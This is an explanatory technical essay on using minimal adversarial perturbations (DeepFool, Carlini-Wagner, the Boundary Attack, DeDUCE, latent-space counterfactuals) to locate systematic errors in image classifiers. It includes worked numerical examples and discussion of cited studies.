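# Using minimal adversarial perturbations to locate systematic errors in image classifiers

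## What are minimal adversarial perturbations and systematic errors?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to the picture's pixels that makes the classifier return a different label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the neural network Inception v3 mislabel photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change too small for people to see.

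Researchers have mostly studied these perturbations as a way to attack classifiers or to measure how easily they can be made to fail. The perturbations may also help locate systematic errors, which are mistakes that a classifier makes on a recognisable kind of picture, such as dogs with pale coats, rather than on scattered images. If the smallest changes that correct these mistakes are similar across images, comparing them might lead a developer to the mistakes' shared cause. This needs to be tested empirically, and several terms must be defined first.

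### Images, scores and the decision boundary

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels becomes a vector x with 10,000 entries, which give the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each class and returns the label of the class with the highest score, which we write as f(x).

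We can picture every possible image as a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie and the label changes from one class to another.

The minimal adversarial perturbation of an image x is the smallest d for which a classifier f gives x + d a different label from x. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defined it in essentially this form, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) kept the definition. Geometrically, d is the shortest path from x across the decision boundary. For deep networks, algorithms usually only approximate d, and in practice the term covers the best approximation they find.

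### What counts as small

Which perturbation is smallest depends on how distance is measured. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) lists four common distances. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity (L∞) is the largest change to any single entry.

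Two alterations of a 10,000-pixel grey image show how far these can disagree:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel brightens by 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

The two changes are the same size under L2. The single white dot is the smaller change under L0 and L1, while the faint overall brightening is smaller under L∞ by a factor of 100.

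The choice of distance affects what a perturbation looks like, regardless of the classifier's mistakes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, point out that L1 favours changes to a few variables, while squared L2 favours small changes spread over all of them. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance matches human perception perfectly, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls reliance on a single norm inadequate for assessing robustness. Relying on a single norm is also a problem when searching for systematic errors, because a pattern that appears in L2 perturbations but not in L1 perturbations may be due more to the choice of L2 than to the classifier.

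### The linear case

One kind of classifier allows an exact answer with pencil and paper. A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here f(x) is the score. The classifier labels x as one class if f(x) is positive and as the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0.

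To reach that surface, d must satisfy w·(x + d) + b = 0, which rearranges to w·d = −f(x). Many different vectors d satisfy this. But a step of a given length changes the score most when it runs straight along w, or straight against it, so the shortest d must be a multiple of w. Put d = tw. Then t‖w‖² = −f(x), where ‖w‖ is the L2 length of w, and therefore

d = −f(x)w/‖w‖²

The length of d is |f(x)|/‖w‖. Purdue University's lecture notes *Min-Distance Attacks* split the formula for d into a direction, w/‖w‖, and a step size, f(x)/‖w‖.

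An "image" of only two pixels can serve as an example, ignoring the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values to keep the numbers round. If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and ‖w‖² is 25. So d = −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length √(5.76 + 10.24) = 4. The altered image is (0.6, 0.8), and its score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

That point lies exactly on the boundary, so the label has not strictly changed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. In the example, the extra 2% brings the score to −0.4, and the label flips.

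For the same image and classifier, the minimal perturbation is different under other distances. Under L∞, it lowers both pixels by the same amount, 20/7 or about 2.86. Under L1, it changes only the pixel with the larger weight, which gives d = (0, −5). The direction of a "minimal" perturbation therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of distance.

A linear classifier with more than two classes has a flat boundary between the predicted class and each other class. The minimal perturbation moves the input to the nearest of these boundaries. Under the L2 norm, this perturbation points along the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

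### Flipping and correcting perturbations

The definition of d uses the classifier's label for an image, not the correct label, so a minimal perturbation can either create an error or remove one. If the classifier correctly labels a dog "dog", the minimal perturbation creates an error and is called a flipping perturbation. It is called a correcting perturbation if the classifier had labelled the dog "cat" and the perturbation changes the label to "dog", though it may not always do so.

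When a classifier has only two classes, any perturbation that changes the label of a misclassified image corrects it. With a thousand classes, the smallest perturbation that changes the label may well produce another wrong one. Correcting the image with a minimal perturbation then requires finding the smallest change that produces the true label, which must be known in advance. That change is at least as large as the smallest one that changes the label at all.

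Definitions of an adversarial perturbation differ for images that the classifier already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner measure an attack against the correct label. In their easiest setting, where any wrong label will do, a misclassified image needs a change of 0, which is true of 20% of images for a classifier that is right 80% of the time. Their definition therefore excludes perturbations that correct an error. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, count an altered image as adversarial whenever the classifier's label changes, "even if the new prediction matches the image's true label". This difference is important when searching for errors, because a correcting perturbation starts from an error the classifier has already made, while a flipping perturbation shows how a correct decision could fail.

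### Adversarial examples and counterfactual images

Treating a flipped label as an error also assumes that the altered picture still shows a dog. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, tests this assumption with an imaginary classifier that never errs. For an image of a handwritten 3, there is still a smallest change that makes this classifier label it "9". But since the classifier is always right, the altered image really is a 9, and the new label is correct.

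In the thought experiment, the perfect classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same thing. A counterfactual, in this literature, is the closest alternative input that would have received a different decision. The two are often equated, and Wachter and colleagues had described the perturbation that DeepFool computes as "a counterfactual by a different name".

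Freiesleben uses two criteria to distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals. First, the classifier must get an adversarial example wrong, whereas it may get a counterfactual right or wrong. Second, an adversarial example need only lie within some chosen distance of the original, whereas a counterfactual must be as close as possible. He gives the first criterion more weight because an alternative slightly too distant to be a counterfactual may still explain something, but an altered image that the classifier labels correctly is not an attack.

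Under these definitions, flipping and correcting perturbations both produce counterfactuals, but only a flipping perturbation can produce one that is also an adversarial example, provided that it falls within the chosen distance. Correcting perturbations are still usually called "adversarial" because the term comes from the study of attacks.

People who make counterfactual images usually also want the result to look like a real picture, which minimal perturbations don't guarantee. Wachter and colleagues suggest that perturbed images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they want further research before anyone relies on counterfactuals to explain decisions about photographs. Freiesleben partly disagrees. He thinks many of these nearby inputs are realistic and merely absent from the training data.

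The dispute matters for diagnosis. If a correcting perturbation moves a photograph of a pale dog into a region where no real photographs lie, the new label may depend on how the classifier extrapolates there and have little to do with why it misclassified the original.

### Systematic errors

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, say a classifier has a systematic error when it has a high probability of error on some group of inputs and a large share of that group has a recognisable concept in common. To measure this, they take the classifier's expected loss on the group and subtract the loss that even the best possible predictor would have. The subtraction excludes errors that no predictor could avoid. For example, photographs of animals in thick fog form a recognisable group with many errors, but the classifier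 is not at fault if nobody could tell the cats from the dogs.

The standard example comes from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), which imagines a training set containing only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Coat colour separates the two classes perfectly, so a model can ignore noses and whiskers and still make no mistakes in training. It then classifies a white dog as a cat with high confidence. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) still uses a version of this example, in which one deliberately biased training set contains 1,740 dark-furred cats and 2,141 light-furred dogs.

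When Bennette and colleagues trained a classifier without black cats, the errors their search found were generally dogs with light fur or dogs on a light background. The classifier's errors may therefore be linked to paleness anywhere in the image, in which case "light-furred dogs" would be too narrow a description. This proposed pattern is a candidate failure mode until someone tests it on held-out images, which were not used to compute, group or interpret the perturbations.

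### The hypothesis

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors due to biased training data cluster in certain parts of the feature space rather than occurring at random. That assumption concerns where the images lie, whereas the hypothesis about perturbations is that errors with a common cause need similar changes to correct them. If a classifier labels dogs as cats because they look pale, then darkening should correct each error, and the correcting perturbations should resemble one another even when the breeds, poses and rooms differ.

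It is plausible that errors with the same cause have similar minimal perturbations, but this can fail. Suppose a classifier mislabels two photographs of pale dogs, one with the dog in the left half and the other with the dog in the right half, and the smallest correction to each darkens only the fur. The errors have the same cause, but the perturbations change no pixels in common, so their cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way, is 0. A comparison of raw pixels would therefore not group these errors together.

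The linear classifier has the opposite problem. Its d is always a multiple of w, so every dog it labels "cat" gets a correcting perturbation in the same L2 direction, whether a pale coat, an odd pose or a blurred lens caused the error. The hypothesis is useful only if the direction to the boundary varies between kinds of error and the method of comparison can handle dogs in different positions in the frame.

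A perturbation's size, direction and visible content can all serve as evidence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treat the size as the classifier's robustness at that image, and a confident label that a tiny change can overturn looks suspect. Because size is a single number, it can rank images but can't show what the top-ranked images have in common. The direction, d divided by its length, records which pixels brighten or darken and in what proportion, so an analyst can group images by it.

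The visible content is what a person sees when looking at d or at the altered image, such as a darker coat or plain static. Of the three, only the visible content lets us describe a property in words, but it is also the least reliable. The change is often too faint to see unless amplified. Freiesleben discusses Browne and Swift, who go further and argue that changes to pixels cannot explain anything to people, since a single pixel has no meaning. He replies that other researchers have produced image counterfactuals that do seem meaningful without first translating the pixels into higher-level concepts.

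A more general objection comes from Wachter and colleagues, who advocate counterfactuals but expect large-scale statistics to be better at uncovering systematic biases than explanations of individual decisions. In their experiment with data on law students, counterfactuals that changed a black student's race were evidence that the model's prediction for that student depended on race, but they note that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, fur colour may have caused an error even if the correcting perturbation doesn't darken any fur. Comparing perturbations across many images partly answers their objection, because the comparison is itself a kind of statistic. However, a pattern in the perturbations still has to predict errors on held-out images before it counts as a systematic error.

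## How is the smallest label-changing perturbation found?

The formula for linear classifiers doesn't apply to deep networks, so researchers use search algorithms that find a small perturbation but can't guarantee it is the smallest. They call these algorithms attacks, even when they use them to study errors. Two attacks can return different perturbations for the same image, so a pattern that recurs across many images may come from the attack rather than the classifier.

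### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks, which consist of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network behaves like a linear function and the formula applies. But different units are at zero in different parts of image space. A network with only 100 units allows up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, and the nearest point on the decision boundary could belong to any of them.

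*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews what researchers have proved about this search. For ReLU networks, Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change up to a given size produces the desired label. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none can.

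Accepting a slightly larger perturbation doesn't make the problem easy. Weng and colleagues showed in 2018 that if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no fast algorithm can guarantee an L1 perturbation within a factor of about ln n of the minimum, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, the factor is about 9. Artelt and colleagues prove a stronger result, under the same assumption, for the objective that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which adds the size of the change to a penalty for missing the desired output. Even for a network with one hidden layer, no fast algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, for any polynomial p.

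These are worst-case results, and the new theorem covers only inputs that are 0 or 1, such as yes-or-no answers on a form. Pixel brightness is close to continuous, a case that Artelt and colleagues describe as largely unexplored. The theorems explain why attacks come without guarantees, but they don't show how much larger than the minimum an attack's perturbation is on a typical photograph.

An attack gives only an upper bound on the length of the smallest label-changing perturbation. If it changes the label with a perturbation of length 3, the minimum is at most 3. The attack may have missed a shorter one because it stopped too early, had poor settings or followed misleading gradients.

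### DeepFool

DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly. It replaces the classifier with a linear approximation that has the same score and gradient (the rates at which the score changes with each pixel) at the current image. It then takes the shortest step to the approximation's boundary. The real boundary is curved, so this step usually misses it. DeepFool makes a new approximation at the new point and steps again until the label changes, then returns the sum of the steps.

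With two classes and a score f, each step is

r = −f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²

For two classes, DeepFool uses the formula for a linear classifier with the gradient ∇f(x) in place of the weights w. With more classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap between the rival's score and the original class's score by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps towards the nearest rival, which may change from step to step.

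A two-pixel example shows how this can go wrong. Let the score be f(x) = x₁x₂ − 1, again ignoring the limits on pixel values, and start at (3, 3), where the score is 8 and the gradient is (3, 3). The first step subtracts 8 × 3/18 = 1.33 from both pixels and reaches (1.67, 1.67), where the score is 1.78. The next two steps reach (1.13, 1.13) and (1.01, 1.01), and the sequence converges to (1, 1), which is on the boundary.

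DeepFool's perturbation has length √8, or 2.83. But the boundary has two closer points, at about (2.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 2.62), both at a distance of √7, or 2.65. DeepFool's perturbation is only 7% too long, but its direction is about 37 degrees away from that of either true minimum. The two minimal perturbations have a cosine similarity of only 0.29 with each other. An attack can therefore estimate the size of a minimal perturbation well and still get its direction badly wrong, which is a problem for grouping perturbations by direction.

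Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation, but the perturbations it found in practice were very small. They measured the size of each one as its L2 length divided by that of the image. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the average was 0.0019. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, averaged 0.047. Part of this gap arises because they gave the fast method one step size for the whole dataset, large enough to make the network mislabel 90% of the images.

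### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner treat the search as a single optimisation problem. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes this as minimising the distance D(x, x + d) while requiring that the classifier give x + d a chosen target label and that every pixel stay between 0 and 1.

The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser. A label jumps from one class to another, so it has no slope to follow. The attack therefore replaces the condition with a penalty and minimises

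D(x, x + d) + c·g(x + d)

Here g is the amount by which the highest-scoring other class outscores the target class, or zero if the target class scores highest. The constant c sets the weight of g relative to the size of the perturbation.

If c is too small, the optimiser keeps the perturbation small and never reaches the target label. In the earlier linear example, the score is 20 and the boundary is 4 units away. Moving a distance s straight towards the boundary lowers the score to 20 − 5s. If D is the squared L2 distance, the optimiser minimises s² + c(20 − 5s) until it reaches the boundary. For c = 1, the best s is 2.5, which leaves a score of 7.5 and the old label. For c = 2, the optimiser reaches the boundary at s = 4. A binary search then tests 1.5, which fails at s = 3.75, and 1.75, which succeeds, and eventually narrows c down to 1.6.

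A larger c does no harm in this example, but in a deep network a large c makes the label term dominate, and the optimiser tends to find a larger perturbation than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the optimisation for a series of values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

Repeating the optimisation is slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed an earlier method that also solves a series of penalised problems. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it took more than 50 seconds per image and produced perturbations with an average relative size of 0.024. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, and its perturbations averaged 0.023.

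Carlini and Wagner chose their formulation after comparing many alternatives, and used it to defeat defensive distillation, a training procedure meant to protect networks against such attacks. Its main advantage for studying errors is that the developer can set the true label as the target and search for a perturbation that corrects the error. Standard DeepFool stops at the first new label, whether or not that label is correct.

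### The Boundary Attack

Both of these attacks need the network's gradients. Someone who tests a commercial classifier from outside may see only the label it returns. Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack for this situation in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It works in the opposite direction from DeepFool, beginning with an image that already has a different label and moving it towards the original:

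1. Start from an image with a different label, such as random noise or a photograph of another class.
2. Take a random step that keeps roughly the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original.
3. Ask the classifier for a label. Keep the new image if its label still differs from the original's, and otherwise discard it and try another random step.
4. Shorten the steps if the classifier rejects too many of them, and lengthen them if it rejects very few.
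5. Stop when the image hardly gets any closer to the original.

*A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes this attack as a random walk on the decision boundary. It performs surprisingly well given how little information it uses. According to Bethge Lab's *2.1 Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a page from the group that developed the attack, its median perturbation is always within a factor of two of the best attack's, and often smaller than DeepFool's or Carlini and Wagner's. It also works against gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without making the classifier much more robust.

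Most of the effort in this search goes into querying the classifier. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries by comparing two directions without locating the exact boundary along either. It tries both directions at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better. In tests on six image classifiers, it produced more successful attacks within a limited number of queries.

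A developer can adapt the Boundary Attack to correct errors by starting from a photograph that the classifier correctly labels "dog", moving towards a misclassified photograph of a dog, and accepting only steps that keep the "dog" label. The difference between the final image and the misclassified photograph is the correcting perturbation. Because the steps are random, two runs on the same misclassified photograph may end at different places on the boundary. Before comparing perturbations across images, it would make sense to compare several runs on one image to see how much of the variation is due to chance.

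### Why the smallest changes look like noise

If a classifier mislabels a pale dog because of its coat, a pixel-level search for the smallest correction will usually add faint static across the whole picture rather than darken the coat, as we might hope it would. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, by Elliott, Law and Russell, discusses two explanations for this.

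A tiny change to every number in an image can move it across the decision boundary because images contain so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose a linear classifier has weights with an average absolute value of 0.01, and we change every number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, always in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 5.9. The same change to only 1,000 numbers around a dog's nose would lower it by about 0.04.

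The second explanation is that a deep network can amplify a change repeatedly, once at each layer. If every layer multiplies a certain pattern by 1.5, 20 layers multiply it by more than 3,300. Researchers call this an exploding gradient. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation will tend to find patterns amplified in this way, whether or not they resemble anything in the picture.

So the static can be a real minimal perturbation that correctly shows where the boundary lies, rather than a failure of the attack, but a person can't identify a cause from it. Three kinds of remedy change what counts as a small perturbation or where the search takes place.

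### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott and colleagues keep the search in pixel space but add a perceptual penalty. They minimise

(M(x′) − T)² + λ‖x′ − x‖² + λ′Σ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖²

Here x′ is the altered image, and M is the score of the original label minus the highest rival score, so the label changes when M falls below zero. T is a target below zero. The second term is the usual penalty on pixel changes. The third adds up how far the outputs C_l of selected layers move, so it penalizes patterns that the network strongly amplifies.

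The resulting changes are still too faint to see directly, but they concentrate on objects. In a photograph of a butterfly among flowers, they cover the butterfly. Elliott and colleagues also ran the pointing game, which checks whether the most strongly changed point lies on the right object. The success rate was 83.4% without the penalty and 85.1% with the best choice of layers. After resizing the images, the rates were 87.1% and 90.8%. The gains from the penalty are modest, and the penalised results come from the best of many settings.

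The choice of layers also affects where the changes appear. When Elliott and colleagues used the changes to draw a box around the object, the error ranged from 0.425 to 0.574 depending on which layers they penalised. Two developers who penalise different layers may find different patterns in the same classifier.

Locating the object is also a different goal from explaining an error. In a picture of a lawnmower, the method highlighted the legs of the person behind it, which Elliott and colleagues count as a localisation error. For someone looking for systematic errors, the legs may be the most useful part of the result, since they suggest that the classifier partly recognises lawnmowers by the people pushing them. Elliott and colleagues also square the changes in their final maps, which removes the difference between brightening and darkening, so such a map could show that a dog's coat matters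 but not that it was too pale.

### Searching a latent space

Another way to avoid static is to search the latent space of a generative model. Each point in this space is a short code that the model turns into a realistic picture, so the search can produce only pictures that the model can generate. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, call their version Counterfactual Attacks. Defuse, which also groups the altered images it produces, starts from a latent space too.

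Counterfactual Attacks first finds a code z from which the generator G draws something close to the original. It then repeatedly updates

z ← z + η∇f(G(z))

where f is the classifier's output for the desired class, η is a small step size and the gradient is with respect to z. The search stops once f reaches a chosen value. No term in this procedure measures distance from the original image. The result stays close only because the search starts there and stops early, so it isn't a minimal perturbation in the strict sense, even within the latent space.

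Goldwasser and Hooker tested the method on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained the classifier for one pass through the data, which gave 97% accuracy and left enough errors to study. Several corrections are easy to interpret. Goldwasser and Hooker attribute the misreading of a 7 as a 1 to a tip that dipped down, and the misreading of an 8 as a 1 to an unconnected base. Each explanation is based on a single image, and nobody tested whether other digits with the same flaw also fool the classifier.

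In one case, the classifier read a 6 as a 0 and gave the correct class a probability of 0.15. The probability rose to 0.27 before the first step because the generator redrew the digit. After 1,000 steps, it reached 0.70 as the stroke at the top left grew longer. More than a fifth of the total improvement therefore came from the redrawing. If a generator always smooths strokes or closes gaps, the same change will appear in many corrected images and look like a shared cause of error.

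The redrawing is a bigger problem with photographs. Goldwasser and Hooker trained the generator StyleGAN3 on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and found that it redrew some faces with a different profile, eyes or hair before any search began. They also used CelebA's labels to measure which attributes changed, and averaged the scores over 100 altered images for each classifier. For the classifier that judged whether a person was young, heavy makeup and lipstick ranked highest.

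Averages like these are almost enough to find systematic errors, but they combine correct and incorrect predictions and don't sort the images into groups. They are also limited to labelled attributes. CelebA has no label for hair length, so "wavy hair" stood in for it in the gender classifier.

### DeDUCE

*DeDUCE* (Höltgen, Schut and colleagues, 2021) aims to produce recognisable changes without a generator by using the classifier's own features, the outputs of a late layer that describe an image more compactly than its pixels do. Before the search, the method runs the training images through the classifier and fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the features of each class. If an altered image's features fall where the distribution for "4" is dense, the image resembles the training 4s, at least as the classifier represents them.

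This works only if distances between features reflect differences between images, so similar images must have similar features, and unusual images must not have the same features as ordinary ones. Höltgen and colleagues therefore require a residual network, a common type of image classifier, trained with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances.

To move an image x′ towards a target class t, DeDUCE proceeds as follows:

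1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss, which is high when the classifier gives t a low probability, and the gradient of the log density of the image's features in the cloud for t.
2. Divide each gradient by the current size of its own quantity, so that the larger quantity doesn't drown out the smaller one, and combine them into g = ∇loss/loss − ∇log p/|log p|.
3. Add 0.6 times the g from the previous round, a device known as momentum, which changed only about 1.3% of the results.
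4. Choose the pixel with the largest entry in g, leaving out any pixel that has already reached its limit of changes.
5. Change this pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss and raises the density, and keep it within the valid range.
6. Repeat until the probability of t exceeds 50%, or give up after 700 rounds.

The pixel-by-pixel approach comes from the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which repeatedly uses gradients to find the pixels that most influence the target class and changes them. JSMA has no term that moves the image towards the target class's training examples. Höltgen and colleagues compared DeDUCE with JSMA and two methods that use additional models. The prototype method, by Van Looveren and Klaise, moves the image's compressed encoding towards the average encoding of nearby examples of the target class. REVISE searches a generator's latent space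 and penalises distance from the original image.

The test used five sets of 100 MNIST images, each with the nine possible target classes, for a total of 5 × 900 image-target pairs:

| Method | Pixels changed (L0) | Total change (L1) | Anomaly score | Failures | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeDUCE | 21.16 | 10.72 | 22.51 | 0.00% | 2.99 |
| JSMA | 25.65 | 12.63 | 23.90 | 3.09% | 1.01 |
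| Prototype method | 155.43 | 38.95 | 22.95 | 0.09% | 109.86 |
| REVISE | 752.46 | 53.86 | 20.09 | 26.80% | 46.66 |

All values except the times are means over the pairs, and lower is better in every column. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so DeDUCE changed about 3% of them and REVISE about 96%. REVISE redraws the whole image, so its L0 is necessarily large.

DeDUCE's advantage over JSMA is less certain than it appears in the table. Höltgen and colleagues ran the three other methods on networks without spectral normalisation, so some of the difference may come from the networks rather than the methods. The averages for distance and realism also leave out every pair for which any method failed. REVISE alone failed on more than a quarter of all pairs, and those may have been the harder ones.

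In a separate comparison of settings, DeDUCE changed 24.47 pixels on average when the gradients of the classification loss and the density term were balanced. The average rose to 25.38 when the classification loss had 100,000 times the weight of the density term, and to 27.36 when the classification loss was removed. The density term therefore did little to reduce the number of changed pixels in this test, although its main purpose is to make the changes look realistic.

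Realism is harder to measure. The anomaly score measures how closely another generator can reproduce an image. Real digits averaged 15.44, but digits that REVISE's generator had merely redrawn averaged 14.64, so they counted as more realistic than real ones. Höltgen and colleagues recognise that this bias favours REVISE and perhaps the prototype method, and that the scores don't always match human judgement.

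The DeDUCE paper includes no user study, so we don't know whether people understand a classifier better after seeing the method's images, and it tests the method only on MNIST. Although the paper presents DeDUCE as a way to explain errors, nearly all of the test must have consisted of turning correctly labelled digits into other digits, because the targets were the classes other than the digit's own. The paper also examines each result separately, without grouping the changes to see whether, for example, many 4s become 9s through the same few pixels. Changes to about 20 pixels would be easier to compare than noise over a whole photograph.

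### Realism and faithfulness

A realism constraint rules out most of the perturbations that would change the label, which makes the remaining changes easier for people to interpret. Which perturbations remain depends on both the classifier and how "realistic" is defined. A counterfactual image is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier has learned, and recent work tries to keep these images faithful without returning to perturbations that look like static.

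*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the last layer of most deep classifiers is linear. In the space of features that feed into this layer, the boundary between two classes is flat, so the linear formula gives the shortest path across it. The paper's method, Mirror-CFE, moves an image's features along this path, through the boundary and up to the starting point's reflection on the other side. A second network then generates an image for each position on the path.

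This makes the path faithful to the classifier, but the pictures still depend on the network that draws them. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained this network with a simple penalty on pixel distance from the original, it learned to add imperceptible noise that changed the label. They replaced the penalty with one that keeps distances between pictures roughly proportional to distances between features. For larger images, the features held too little fine detail for a sharp picture, so they passed details from the classifier's earlier layers to the drawing network.

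Blurring an altered image and checking whether it keeps its new label can reveal hidden noise. In a test on MNIST, the images from Mirror-CFE and two generator-based methods, C3LT and ExpGAN, all had the target label before blurring. Afterwards, 99% of Mirror-CFE's images still had it, compared with 79% for C3LT and 61% for ExpGAN.

However, the blur test can miss adversarial images. On clothing and blood cells, Mirror-CFE's first images past the boundary also scored 99% after blurring, yet Chowdhury and colleagues judged most of the examples they displayed to be adversarial, with no meaningful visible change. Visible changes appeared only further along the path, so even a method built for faithfulness often needed a larger than minimal perturbation to produce a change that a person could interpret.

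Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, search for a label-changing perturbation without using a generator. They start with a scan that the classifier labels healthy and look up the most similar scan that it labels diseased. For the diseased scan, they have already computed a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the "diseased" label when all other pixels are blank. They place a small patch on the healthy scan and shift its pixel values step by step towards the values in that set, enlarging the patch if the label doesn't change.

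Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. On the brain scans, the better of its two versions changed the label in 85% of cases within a tight limit on perceptual distance. On the skin photographs, the figure was 67% under a looser limit, and the generative methods changed the label more often once larger changes were allowed. Kelly and colleagues don't require the patches to look like real disease, because they want to find out what the classifier labels as disease. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

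Kelly and colleagues' comparison with a generative adversarial network (GAN) is directly relevant to finding common patterns. The GAN changed the label of most brain scans, but every altered scan was further from its original, in L1 and L2 distance, than 99% of the scans in the dataset were from each other. The altered scans were also much more alike than the originals. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned a shortcut that turned every scan into nearly the same picture, though they add that shortcuts in the classifier may have made this worse. A diffusion model, another type of generator, made the brain scans less alike.

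Grouping the GAN's images would have produced one tight cluster, which an analyst could easily mistake for a single cause behind all the classifier's decisions. Patches have a weaker version of the same problem, since the analyst chooses their initial shape and the retrieved scan determines their position. When using a generator, the analyst can compare each altered image with both the original and the generator's unaltered redrawing of it, so that changes due to redrawing alone don't count as evidence about the classifier. The analyst can also repeat the search without a generator and check whether the same pattern appears.

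## Can the size of the perturbation alone point to errors?

An analyst can run an attack on every image, rank the images by the size of their minimal perturbations, and look at those that needed the least change. This method requires neither realistic altered images nor a comparison of perturbation directions. Two studies used such rankings to look for faults in image classifiers. Both ranked the original images and did not group the perturbations or the perturbed images.

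### Prototypes and criticisms

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, measured perturbation size crudely, by counting attack steps. They repeated the fast gradient sign method, recomputing the gradient after each small step. They treated images that keep their label after ten steps as prototypes, which are typical of what the classifier has learned about a class, and images that lose their label after one step as criticisms, which fit the class poorly. If each step changes a pixel by at most ε, an image that flips after k steps has a minimal L∞ perturbation no larger than kε.

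Prototypes are fairly rare. In a related experiment on 20 ImageNet classes, ten perturbation steps of size 0.001 cut the accuracy of ResNet-101, a widely used network, from 77.31% to 7.96%, so only about one in ten of the correctly labelled images were still labelled correctly.

Stock and Cisse tested whether such images help people understand a class. In each round, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw six images from each of six classes and had to decide which class a target image came from. A random guess would be right one time in six.

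Stock and Cisse compared the attack with two other ways of choosing the six images. MMD-critic, an earlier method by Kim and colleagues, picks prototypes that together match the distribution of the data, and criticisms from the parts that the prototypes match worst. A simpler baseline takes images with a probability above 0.9 as prototypes and below 0.1 as criticisms. The success rates, with the reported standard deviations in brackets, were:

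| How the images were chosen | Three prototypes, three criticisms | Six prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 57.06% (3.22) | 55.02% (3.23) |
| MMD-critic | 50.64% (3.25) | 53.18% (3.24) |
| Classifier's probability | 49.36% (3.26) | 52.44% (3.25) |

Six random images gave 49.80% (3.25). The study had 1,600 valid answers in total, after Stock and Cisse discarded those that took less than 20 seconds or more than 3 minutes.

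The reported deviations are about the size of the standard error for a percentage based on 235 answers, which is roughly the number per condition if 1,600 answers were split over seven conditions. If the deviations are standard errors, the attack's 6.4-point lead over MMD-critic has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The 7.3-point lead over random images is not much stronger evidence of a real difference.

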